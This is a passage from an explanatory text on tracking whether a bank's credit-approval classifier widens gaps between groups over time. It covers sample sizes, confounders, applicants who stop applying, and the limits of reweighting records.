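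This requires a lot of data. If about half of the people in a category have good credit a year later, the bank needs about 800 people in that category from each group before a 5-point difference between the groups is twice its standard error. A 5-point difference in the transitions produced the second bank's long-run approval gap of 7.5 points.

The bank could not tell from a mismatch alone whether the classifier or something else, such as a recession, had worsened people's credit. It could introduce the classifier in some regions first and compare them with the rest, but the comparison would fail if people everywhere heard about the change and responded to it.

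If a factor has changed, the bank can re-estimate it and retrain. It could also plan fewer rounds at a time, which would make Hu and Zhang's convergence condition easier to meet. Methods that reconstruct people's histories need the same updates, because outdated group averages add to their errors.

Withdrawal is easy to miss if the bank monitors only its applicants. Suppose that everyone whom the second bank approved in round 1 applies again, but only half of those it refused do. Then 81% of s+ and 75% of s− apply, as in the earlier example. The approval gap among applicants falls from 7.2 to 6.2 points, because the people who stay away mostly have poor credit, and more of them belong to s−. But the gap in the share of each whole group that gets a loan rises to 8.5 points. To notice this, the bank has to compare the number of applications from each group with the number of people in that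 group who could have applied.

Counting applications would show that people had left, but not whether they would repay a loan or how a loan would affect their credit. Weighting can't provide this information, because it only changes how much existing records count. If the number of approved borrowers in a group fell from 10,000 to 100, the margin of error in Valdrighi and colleagues' bound would grow about tenfold, even if the remaining borrowers were typical of the group. If nobody in the group applied, there would be no records to weight, and the overlap condition would fail because people who don't apply have no chance of approval.

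A credit bureau could tell the bank how the credit of people who had stopped applying was changing, but not how a loan from the bank would have affected them. To find that out, the bank would have to persuade some of them to apply again and then lend to them.
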